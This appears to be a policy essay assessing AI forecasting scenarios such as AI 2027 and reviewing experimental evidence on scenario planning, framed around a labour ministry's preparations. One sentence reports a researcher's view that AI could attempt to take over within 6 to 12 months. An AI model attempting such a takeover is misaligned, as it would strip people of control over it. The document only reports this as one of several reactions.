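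The invariant subspace proof alone made the line about breakthroughs out of date, at least in mathematics, less than six months after the office published its minimum for 2030. The limit on novel insights no longer holds in mathematics either. It may be weakening in other fields, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest public model solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

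The office seems to have expected AI to surpass mathematicians only if progress continued at full speed. Its low trajectory does let AI beat experts in "verifiable" domains, where a computer can check the answer, and its glossary counts some mathematics among them. But its examples of these domains include mathematics only for the middle trajectory. For the low one, it lists optimisation instead.

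Companies publish their successes but rarely their failed attempts, so these proofs show that AI can sometimes make a breakthrough, but not how often. A research institute deciding whether to hire would also need to know the success rate.

Results differ for work that no computer can check. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work include graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and people grade the results. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average. By mid-November a newer model scored about 82%, still short of the standard for employees. Hong did find that two models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

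In November 2026, the low scenario's predicted limit on open-ended work still held, as did its claim that skilled people have better judgement. Its distinction between work that can and cannot be checked automatically has held up better than its predicted limit on breakthroughs. But a rise from 65% to 82% in a few weeks, if the tasks were comparable, suggests that officials should not count on the remaining limits lasting until 2030.

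Slow Burn is still useful to the labour ministry. Job losses in the scenario are small because legal worries, unreliable systems and public opposition lead firms to give AI little autonomy, and a proof about operators does not change those conditions. A science ministry that used the same scenario to plan research funding would need to revise more of it.

### Two accounts from 2021

Older official scenarios made fewer testable predictions. In March 2021, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American government, published *Global Trends 2040*. The council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. It cited an OECD estimate that automation could eliminate 9% of existing jobs within 15 to 20 years and radically change about a third. It also mentioned that a future system might achieve AGI.

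None of this looks wrong so far, and the date has not arrived. But the council based its five scenarios on how severe global problems become, how states and other actors deal with one another, and what governments prioritise. None of the five depended on how capable AI would be, so language models that can do much office work by 2026 would fit any of them, and so would language models that were never very useful. A labour ministry that read the report in 2021 would have learned that AI was important, but not whether it needed a plan by 2025 or 2040.

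Five months later Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to work at OpenAI, published an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote an account of 2022, then an account of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and so on to 2026. The unsigned article *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits the essay, which appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, with predicting the boom in chatbots and the technique of having models reason in steps before answering.

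The essay also had clear misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a program that ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league. He also thought AI-driven propaganda and censorship would help split the internet into separate ideological territories, but nothing on that scale has happened.

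The essay's record is still better than that of most forecasts from 2021, and its claims were specific enough for readers to tell which were right. But people remember this essay because it did well, and many others wrote predictions about AI that year. Testing whether the method works would require collecting and grading all the equally detailed ones, including those that nobody now reads.

### *AI 2027* and its method

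In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed scenario than Kokotajlo's earlier one. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI increasingly automates the company's own research. During 2027 this leads from AI that can do all of the company's coding to superintelligence. The team drew on trends, war games and expert comments. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending, then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches from roughly the same starting point.

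Unlike the British office, the AI 2027 team aimed for predictive accuracy. Eli Lifland, a co-author, acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. The scenario's readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

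Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can easily differ from their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 55% spread over later years or never. 2027 is then the most likely single year, but there is still a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of it. If 2027 passes without AGI, that alone will be weak evidence against such a forecast.

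The intermediate dates are more useful for testing. The authors compare AI's actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted by the same date, and express the result as a pace. A pace of 1 means AI is progressing as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-year | 74.5% |
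| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth this by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

In the first row, the score rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 points the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's. If that pace held, an event 21 months into the scenario would happen after about 32 months, and one 33 months in would happen after about 51. The move from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027.

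### How far to trust the grades

The authors graded themselves, much as the conservation panel did, but some of their choices lowered their mark. Weighting all 15 numerical predictions equally would have given a pace of 75%. They averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would have dominated the result.

They were less strict about the descriptive parts and judged most of them to be on pace. They admit that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it. A reader commented that they had predicted models would be "frequently" updated without saying how often, and had not named the company they considered to be ahead. On METR's time horizons, AI was keeping up with a central version of their model, but progressing at only two-thirds of the speed shown in the graph they had originally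 shared. That graph contained an error, and it was all that readers could have relied on.

In a second, more favorable grading in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Progress had probably sped up, but they had also dropped several old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it makes the figure an incomplete assessment of the whole scenario.

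They also found an error that a change of pace can't explain. In the story, China's government "wakes up" in mid-2026, merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened. A pace of 75% describes a world that follows the same course more slowly, not one in which China never centralises its AI work. The ministry could reasonably use the authors' pace to estimate when AI will automate coding, but not to predict whether governments will respond as the story says.

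### Nineteen months of revisions

The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions since they published the scenario.

| Date | The authors' view |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | AI is progressing at 65% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding is 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves to mid-2028 |
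| August 2026 | AI is progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | An AI better at AI research than the best people will probably arrive in 2027 |

The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows concern different milestones, so they don't form a single series, but they still show that the authors came to expect slower progress during 2025 and then returned to something close to their original expectations in 2026.

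In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In February and August, they had found that a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up software research, was behind schedule. AI improved in those months, but much of the change probably came from better evidence about something outsiders had been guessing at. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

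This is an unusually clear failure of a forecasting model, and the authors reported it themselves. They then forecast what comes next partly with a version of the model restricted to the cases that matched the new estimate, and partly with simpler extrapolations. Most of the extrapolations pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

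### Outside assessments

FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the scenario's timeline models before publication, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of the forecasters wrote that the story had felt far-fetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close". This assessment is more persuasive than the authors' own grade because FutureSearch had publicly disagreed with the scenario.

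The *AI 2027 tracker* has a page for each prediction, listing the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the person who runs the site approves each change. He has no connection with *AI 2027*'s authors, but he calibrates some of his judgments against their grades, so the tracker is only partly independent of them.

Critics of the November revision mostly accept that AI research has become faster but question the conclusions drawn from this. The scenario's authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only progress towards automating AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from hospitals, courts or insurers before it could do their work, and collecting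 those data could take years. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) draws the same distinction but is more worried. Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next one arrive sooner, even without more computing power. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, which range from scepticism to the researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI could attempt to take over within 6 to 12 months.

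Tadepalli's objection is the most important one for employment policy. The evidence of 2026 supports the first half of *AI 2027*, in which AI transforms software and then AI research, much better than it supports the second half. The labour ministry needs to know whether the first half will lead to the second. Epoch found that models still fall short on ordinary research work, which gives some reason to think that this will not happen automatically.

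"Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, has a similar record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that AI companies' revenue was well behind his projection. It listed his central predictions, AGI by 2027 and an American government project to build it, as unresolved. Early assessments of such scenarios mostly cover the easiest predictions, because the writers could already partly see the period they describe first.

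Later grades may also be harder to interpret because, since August, the *AI 2027* forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters have also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If companies or governments do slow down and 2027 ends without an automated AI researcher, that result will neither refute nor confirm the forecast. The forecasters could reduce this problem by stating now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss, and how many months of delay it would excuse.

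## What experiments show about scenarios and judgment

A scenario can fail to predict what happens and still improve its readers' judgment, and many practitioners defend the method on these grounds. Chermack and colleagues (2026), six scenario researchers, hold that scenarios can help compensate for narrow thinking and overconfidence, and that they have helped leaders develop more flexible strategies. Experimenters have tested both ideas, but on people judging such things as freight routes, fisheries or the future of Canada. Applying their results to our labour ministry assumes that officials would respond to AI scenarios in much the same way.

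### Two experiments that disagree

When people give ranges that they believe are 90% likely to contain the right answer, about one range in ten should miss it. Usually far more do, because the ranges are too narrow.

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios would widen such ranges by asking MBA students to forecast strategic issues of their own choice, such as a company's profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less confident. Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite when they asked undergraduate psychology students for forecasts covering five decades, on subjects such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios expressed more confidence than a control group.

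Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges without the stories, just by spending longer on the question. His students also knew more about their subjects. A story about a familiar company may remind a manager of something she had overlooked, but a psychology student may know little about Chicago's future murder rate beyond what the story tells him.

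The results may not contradict each other, because the two experiments measured different things. A student who widens a forecast of market share from 10–12% to 5–20% may feel more confident that the true figure lies inside the range.

Schoemaker explains his result by a second bias, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. For example, someone might think insurers are more likely to dismiss their claims staff after a recession than to dismiss them at all. A vivid scenario makes a remote outcome feel more likely, which widens a range that was too narrow. On this account, scenario planning uses one bias to counteract another, with no guarantee that the two will cancel out.

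### Freight experts and their scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues found that all the experiments in their review had used students, so they ran three of their own with practitioners, as part of a project on American freight transport. Each took place at a public agency that was choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies told them their views would inform real plans.

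A few days before the workshop, the experts answered an online questionnaire about each investment. In the first two studies, it asked whether the agency should make the investment and how confident they were in that advice. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. Experts read their scenario at home and discussed it at the workshop with roughly 10 to 15 others. Each divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups watched videos of all the scenarios, compared their verdicts and answered a third time.

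The first workshop, at a state transport department, covered 16 investments. Between the first and third questionnaires, experts changed their advice or their level of confidence in 189 of 343 judgments (55%), but the number of "highly certain" answers went only from 158 to 157. The second workshop, at an ocean port, covered 15 investments. Experts there changed 198 of 285 judgments (69%), while their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios neither raises nor lowers confidence in general, which contradicts both of the student experiments.

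None of the three workshops had a control group, since the agencies wanted every expert's opinion on the scenarios. This matters most for the number of changed judgments, because people who answer the same questionnaire twice, several days apart, often give slightly different answers for no particular reason. More judgments may have changed at the port than at the transport department because the port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence instead of four, which gave experts more ways to differ from their earlier answers. A day of talking to other freight experts could also have changed people's minds without any scenarios.

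The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, Phadnis and colleagues found that after experts worked with just one scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgments (63%) became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 22 of 70 (31%) when it had found the investment wasteful. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so it is unlikely that an investment's supporters simply happened to get the scenario that suited it.

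Even this result is partly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on which investments were useful. An expert who came to like a rail line during the morning, for whatever reason, would probably have given it more points and then recommended it more strongly. But if the effect is real, it shows a risk of using a single scenario. Officials who had read only Transformation Economy, the British scenario with mass layoffs, would tend to favour measures suited to mass layoffs.

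The experts who started out most certain changed their judgments least often. In both workshops they changed about 36% of them after one scenario, while everyone else changed more than 70%. Some of this gap comes from the scale, since an expert already at the top of it cannot report more confidence. Phadnis and colleagues suspect that it takes a very elaborate scenario to influence senior executives who know their industry well.

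### A preference for flexibility

The third workshop tested what kind of investment people prefer. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose a strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, which gave 351 pairs of answers. The four options ran from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure and deciding later (the most flexible).

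| Option | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1, least flexible | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4, most flexible | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

Support for the least flexible option fell by 53 answers, and most of the gain went to the third option. Phadnis and colleagues tested these changes as if all the answers were independent, but each expert gave 13, so five people who changed their minds about nearly everything could account for the whole fall. The experts could also see from the questionnaire how flexible each option was. If the afternoon followed the usual plan, they had just discussed which investments would be useful in every scenario and which only in some. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

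*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer-based experiment in which people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. The strategy had to meet several objectives despite great uncertainty. One group used a decision tool that presented the future as scenarios, and the other used a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the attention that group paid to the worst futures.

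The comparison with forecasts makes this the most useful result for a ministry deciding how to brief its officials. However, a statistically significant difference can still be small. Lempert helped to develop robust decision making, so he had some stake in showing that scenarios lead people to robust strategies. Those strategies do not always perform best on average, as the ministry's choice between waiting and building in stages showed.

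### Do people decide better?

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, officials might approve a scheme that "saves 9,000 of 10,000 jobs" but reject one that "loses 1,000 of 10,000 jobs". Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves.

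The result on framing is the stronger of the two. Giving opposite answers to the same question is a mistake whatever happens later, so the researchers could see an improvement without waiting. Students' ratings of their own decisions may only show that they enjoyed the method or found it thorough.

*The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso, 2023) reports a more recent experiment that found much less. Eleven employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students had ten minutes to choose between two product concepts, one of which might be more profitable and the other better for the environment. They then rated how they had made the decision. In a second round with new concepts, 28 of the 47 also saw how each concept would fare in two future scenarios. Ratings for six of seven good practices, such as considering uncertainty,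 changed more favourably in the scenario group than in the control group, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

For three of the six practices, the scenario group did not improve but only held steady or declined less than the control group. The clearest sign of a benefit was that people with scenarios felt they understood the context better (p = 0.06), but the questionnaire had 16 statements, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong. Those people had also received more information than the others, and extra information of another kind might have helped as much. The experiment is not good evidence that scenarios fail either, because with groups of 19 and 28, the researchers could reliably have detected only a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations.

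### Less rational and more intuitive

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, report much larger effects. They surveyed 170 people from ten American organisations before and after scenario workshops, along with 44 people who did not take part. The questionnaire measures five decision-making styles, each from 1 to 5. "Dependent" means relying on other people's advice, "avoidant" means putting decisions off, and "spontaneous" means making them in a hurry.

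| Style | Scenario group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 → 2.71 | 2.97 → 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 → 4.02 | 2.68 → 2.66 |
| Dependent | 2.85 → 3.57 | 2.89 → 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 → 1.67 | 2.31 → 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 → 1.85 | 3.01 → 2.94 |

Bodin and colleagues welcome the change as a move away from linear thinking and towards creativity and collaboration. But people score as rational by agreeing that they plan important decisions carefully, decide logically and double-check their sources. A labour ministry would have reason to worry if its officials came back from a workshop saying they did less of this. Parolin and colleagues point out that a change of style does not clearly make decisions better or worse.

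The effects are also suspiciously large. The questionnaire is supposed to measure habits, yet intuition scores rose by about one and a half standard deviations over a few workshops. Participants may have described how they had just been working rather than how they usually decide. The comparison group, made up of volunteers, scored 0.8 points lower on rationality at the start, so the two groups were not very alike. Thomas Chermack had also designed the scenario process that his team was testing.

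### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The main evidence against scenarios comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers almost 20 years of forecasts by political experts, most of whom did little better than if they had given every possible outcome the same probability. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, did better than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything.

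Tetlock then put some of the experts through scenario exercises about whether Canada would break up and how Japan's economy would develop. Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic question. They then saw the same future divided into many branches and gave a probability for each. The branches combined election results, the outcome of a referendum in Quebec, the state of the economy and the level of acrimony.

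Exactly one of the possible outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The experts' probabilities did at first, but after they considered the branches, the total averaged 1.58. The error was larger for foxes, who had been the better forecasters, with an average total of 2.09. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the effect was also stronger for specialists than for people outside their own field, for stories about change than for stories about continuity, and for more detailed scenarios. The elaborate scenarios that Phadnis and colleagues recommend for senior executives might therefore distort the executives' judgment more than simpler ones would.

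An invented example shows how this could affect the labour ministry. Its advisers first give AI an 80% chance of slowing, a 15% chance of continuing at the same pace and a 5% chance of taking off. A facilitator then asks them to imagine different routes to each future. They can think of only one way for AI to slow, and leave it at 80%. They think of two ways for it to continue at the same pace, which they put at 19% each, and four ways for it to take off, which they put at 10% each.

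| Future | Before | After, added up | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI slows | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| AI continues | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| AI takes off | 5% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Each 10% looks modest on its own, so the advisers don't notice that their estimate of the chance of a take-off has risen fivefold, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. With the payoffs that the ministry used to compare its plans, waiting was the best choice on average before the exercise. Afterwards, the best choice is to build the payment system in stages, by 6.25 to 5.01.

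Facilitators often end such an exercise by making people adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100%. The table shows why this may not help, since rescaling removes the surplus but keeps the distorted proportions. When Tetlock's experts had to correct their totals, the hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while the foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. Collins reports that this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the chapter for Econlib (2006), notes that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy "limited", which seems fair, since the exercises covered two countries. Canada stayed together, so any method that made its break-up seem likelier was bound to look inaccurate, but totals above 100%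 are a mistake whatever happened.

Scenario planners can reply that they were never trying to forecast. Intelligence agencies treat scenario generation and forecasting as separate tasks to some extent. According to *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke et al., 2019), analysts learn different techniques for each. Most published AI scenarios also give no probabilities that could add up to 158%. But without written probabilities, nobody can check whether the scenarios have inflated the odds a ministry is implicitly acting on.

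The same process seems to explain both the benefit Schoemaker found and the harm Tetlock found. Imagining an outcome makes it feel more likely, which helps people who had underestimated it and misleads those who had not. Tetlock's experts expected too much change before they did any exercises. People who judge AI may expect too little, since British officials in 2023 wrote a lowest-progress scenario that actual progress had exceeded by early 2026. Stories about rapid progress could have improved those officials' estimates, but only because the estimates were too low.

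Tetlock also found that experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Exercises in which they reconsidered the conditions of the time and what else might have happened partly corrected their memories. A ministry could use such an exercise when it reviews its own record on AI, as long as it doesn't ask for probabilities of the alternative histories, because the experts' probabilities for these also added up to more than 1.

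### A test against real events

The best test of whether thinking in scenarios improves forecasts comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues describe the experiment in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They recruited well over a thousand volunteers and, in the first year, randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Participants then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

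Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar events and to average several estimates. The table gives simple averages over people who worked alone, people who could see the crowd's forecasts and people who worked in teams. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

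| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the year, people with scenario training forecast significantly better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week after a question opened, which makes sense if imagining possibilities helps most when there is little news to go on. The advantage of probability training lasted until the question closed. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped the scenario course.

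These results do not refute Tetlock's earlier ones, because the scenario course warned people against the mistakes he had found, which were overpredicting change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The benefit may have come from these warnings rather than from imagining futures. A short online course is also very different from a planning workshop, and the average question stayed open for only 102 days, so the results don't show whether scenarios would improve a forecast of employment in 2030.

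### Changed judgment and better judgment

The best-supported effect is that a scenario moves people's judgment towards whatever it makes vivid. Schoemaker's wider ranges, the port experts' changes of mind and Tetlock's inflated totals all fit this pattern, though the researchers measured it in different ways. There is reasonable but thinner evidence that scenarios make people prefer flexible or robust plans, mainly from the 27 transport experts and the fishery experiment. Results on confidence conflict, and most of the evidence that scenarios improve decisions is participants' own opinion.

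Chermack and colleagues therefore seem too sure of their claim about overconfidence. Schoemaker and Shardul Phadnis are both among those six researchers, and Phadnis's own experiments found no general fall in confidence. Even a reliable fall would not prove that judgment had improved. Wider ranges would help someone whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, but if the ranges already contain it nine times out of ten, widening them would only make them less informative. Researchers can tell which is true only by comparing the ranges with what happens, which would take 30 years for the freight experts' judgments because they were looking that far ahead.

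Ministries also make most decisions in groups, and Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, asks which unit of analysis experiments on scenario planning should use. Discussion could correct some of an individual's mistakes. In Tetlock's research, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. But errors cancel out only when they point in different directions. If a workshop makes everyone overestimate the same dramatic outcome, the group's average will be too high.

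A labour ministry would struggle to settle these questions by experimenting on its own staff. In the tournament, scenario training improved accuracy by about 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 390 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, far more than attend a workshop. The ministry could more easily have officials write down their probabilities before and after reading the scenarios, check that each set adds up to 100%, and ask anyone who raised a probability what evidence persuaded them.

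A preference for flexible plans needs the same scrutiny, because flexibility can delay necessary work. Half of the transport experts' final answers still favoured specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues think this may be because engineers had rated American roads as poor, so some investments looked urgent in any future. If a bridge is needed in every scenario, keeping the money uncommitted only delays its construction. The labour ministry would face a similar delay if it put off committing to its emergency payment system, which takes a year to build.

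## Whether foresight improves preparedness

Better judgment helps people who lose their jobs only if someone notices the warning, a decision-maker takes it seriously, the government provides money and legal authority, and the new system is ready when people need it. An analyst in a labour ministry might notice that insurers have stopped advertising for claims handlers and persuade the minister to build an emergency payment system. The treasury would then have to fund the system, parliament would have to authorise the payments, and the software would have to work when the claims arrived.

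If any step between foresight and preparedness fails, the effort put into the earlier steps is wasted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that analysts notice in time, a 60% chance that the minister then acts, a 40% chance that money and authority follow, and a 70% chance that the system is ready when the layoffs come. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 15%. Perfect scanning would raise it only to 17%, but doubling the chance of getting money and authority would raise it to 30%. A government could therefore improve its scanning and scenarios for years and be hardly any better prepared if the later steps remain unlikely to succeed.

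### Companies that plan and companies that profit

Most attempts to measure the results of foresight come from business. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) reviewed 137 articles and found only two studies that tested whether scenario planning improves an organisation's performance. In one of them, researchers interviewed senior managers at nine companies, who were not neutral judges of their own methods.

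Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published the other study in 2001. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), 22 of Britain's 28 water companies answered the researchers' survey, and 17 of those used scenarios. Scenario use was associated with rising returns on capital but declining customer service, though the results were only weakly significant. The researchers also studied IT consultancies, about 100 of 2,000 of which used scenario planning. They compared 50 users with 50 non-users, and the users had higher profits and returns on capital.

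Phadnis and colleagues point out that the success may have come first, since a profitable consultancy can spare people for weeks of scenario work and a struggling one probably can't. The consultancies that used scenarios also reported greater internal efficiency. This surprised Phelps's team, because scenarios deal with the world outside the firm, but it supports Phadnis and colleagues' point if well-run firms do more planning of every kind. Balarezo and Nielsen call the study's results "tenuous at best", since the samples were small and the researchers left many other influences uncontrolled.

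The water companies' service worsened, and Phelps's team suggested that scenarios had helped the companies concentrate on returns, possibly at their customers' expense. Scenarios could similarly make a labour ministry better at protecting its budget than at paying claimants.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to separate cause from effect by measuring foresight first and performance seven years later. In autumn 2008 they surveyed managers at large European companies and got usable answers from 83. They scored each company on three stages: noticing change, interpreting it, and trying out a response. A company's overall level, from 1 to 4, was that of its weakest stage, so a company that scanned well but failed to act still scored low.

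They also scored how much foresight each company needed, taking the higher of its ratings for market complexity and market volatility. They then compared the two levels.

| Foresight in 2008 | Rohrbeck and Kum's label | Approximate average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the need | Vigilant | 16% |
| Exceeded the need | Neurotic | 10% |
| One level too low | Vulnerable | 10% |
| Two or more levels too low | In danger | 9% |

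The overall average was 12%. Vigilant companies made up 63% of those in the top fifth of their industry and 24% of those in the bottom fifth.

In 2008, the top-performing companies were less prepared than the weakest. Rohrbeck and Kum suspect that successful firms saw little need to prepare. The finding counts against the simplest version of the objection, that strong companies just do more foresight, but it leaves other explanations open. The survey took place during the financial crisis, when a company's profits were a poor guide to its underlying strength. Managers who build a foresight unit because their firm is in trouble may also cut costs or replace old products, and either could explain a recovery.

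Another of their comparisons favours the vigilant companies because they started lower on average, and a company that starts in the top performance group cannot move up. Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of vigilant companies moved into a higher group, compared with 9% of the rest.

Rohrbeck and Kum call differences of more than 15% significant, but they did not run a statistical test. Their figures imply that about 10 of the 16 top performers were vigilant, compared with about 4 of the 17 weakest. If foresight made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance roughly 4% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. Missing data is a bigger problem, because Rohrbeck and Kum found 2015 profits for only 70 of the 83 companies and changes in market value for only 42. If some of the missing companies had failed, leaving them out could have shifted the result in either direction.

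The neurotic companies lost 6% of their market value on average, while the vigilant ones gained 75%. Probably only about seven of the 42 companies were neurotic, so one or two bad results could account for the loss. It is still plausible that foresight can be excessive, since a ministry that puts its best people to work on scenarios has fewer left to run the payment system.

Together, these studies give modest evidence that large companies do better after matching their foresight to their markets. They offer little evidence about governments, which have no profits to compare. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* compared groups that were not randomly assigned, and its participants did not come to see their organisation as significantly more agile.

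### When managers hear a warning

In a 2009 review commissioned by the European Environment Agency, a RAND team examined 52 works and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. The verdict carries some weight because the researchers, who included Robert Lempert, one of the developers of robust decision making, use scenarios themselves. Hodgkinson and Healey complain in *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* that the literature is full of apparent success stories, which appeal to advocates but are "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint".

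Such stories can still show what happens between a warning and a response. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Caplice, Phadnis and Sheffi, 2016) mentions a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers used scenario planning and reduced its dependence on Enron, and the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. The paper also describes how a scenario about a deregulated, global market persuaded managers at UPS to invest in retail locations.

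In both cases, the people who considered the scenario could also spend money to prepare for it, which an analyst in a labour ministry usually can't do. Also, people retell the credit union's story because Enron collapsed. Other lenders may have paid to prepare for the failure of a sponsor that is still in business, and nobody writes about them.

Decision-makers sometimes receive a warning and refuse to deal with it. In 2002 Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright described their own failed attempt to use scenarios with a company's senior managers. The managers faced such serious threats, and had such poor options, that they avoided engaging with the scenarios. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* explains this with a psychological theory that people who see only bad choices reduce the stress by putting off the decision or finding reasons to carry on as before. A frightening scenario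 can therefore strengthen existing habits instead of changing them.

This explanation is convenient for people who run scenario exercises, because it lets them blame the client. Balarezo and Nielsen also mention that the exercise may have come too early for a company in a slow-moving industry. Still, the psychological explanation suggests that officials who show a minister a scenario with mass layoffs and a shrinking tax base should bring at least one affordable response to the same meeting, such as the first stage of the payment system.

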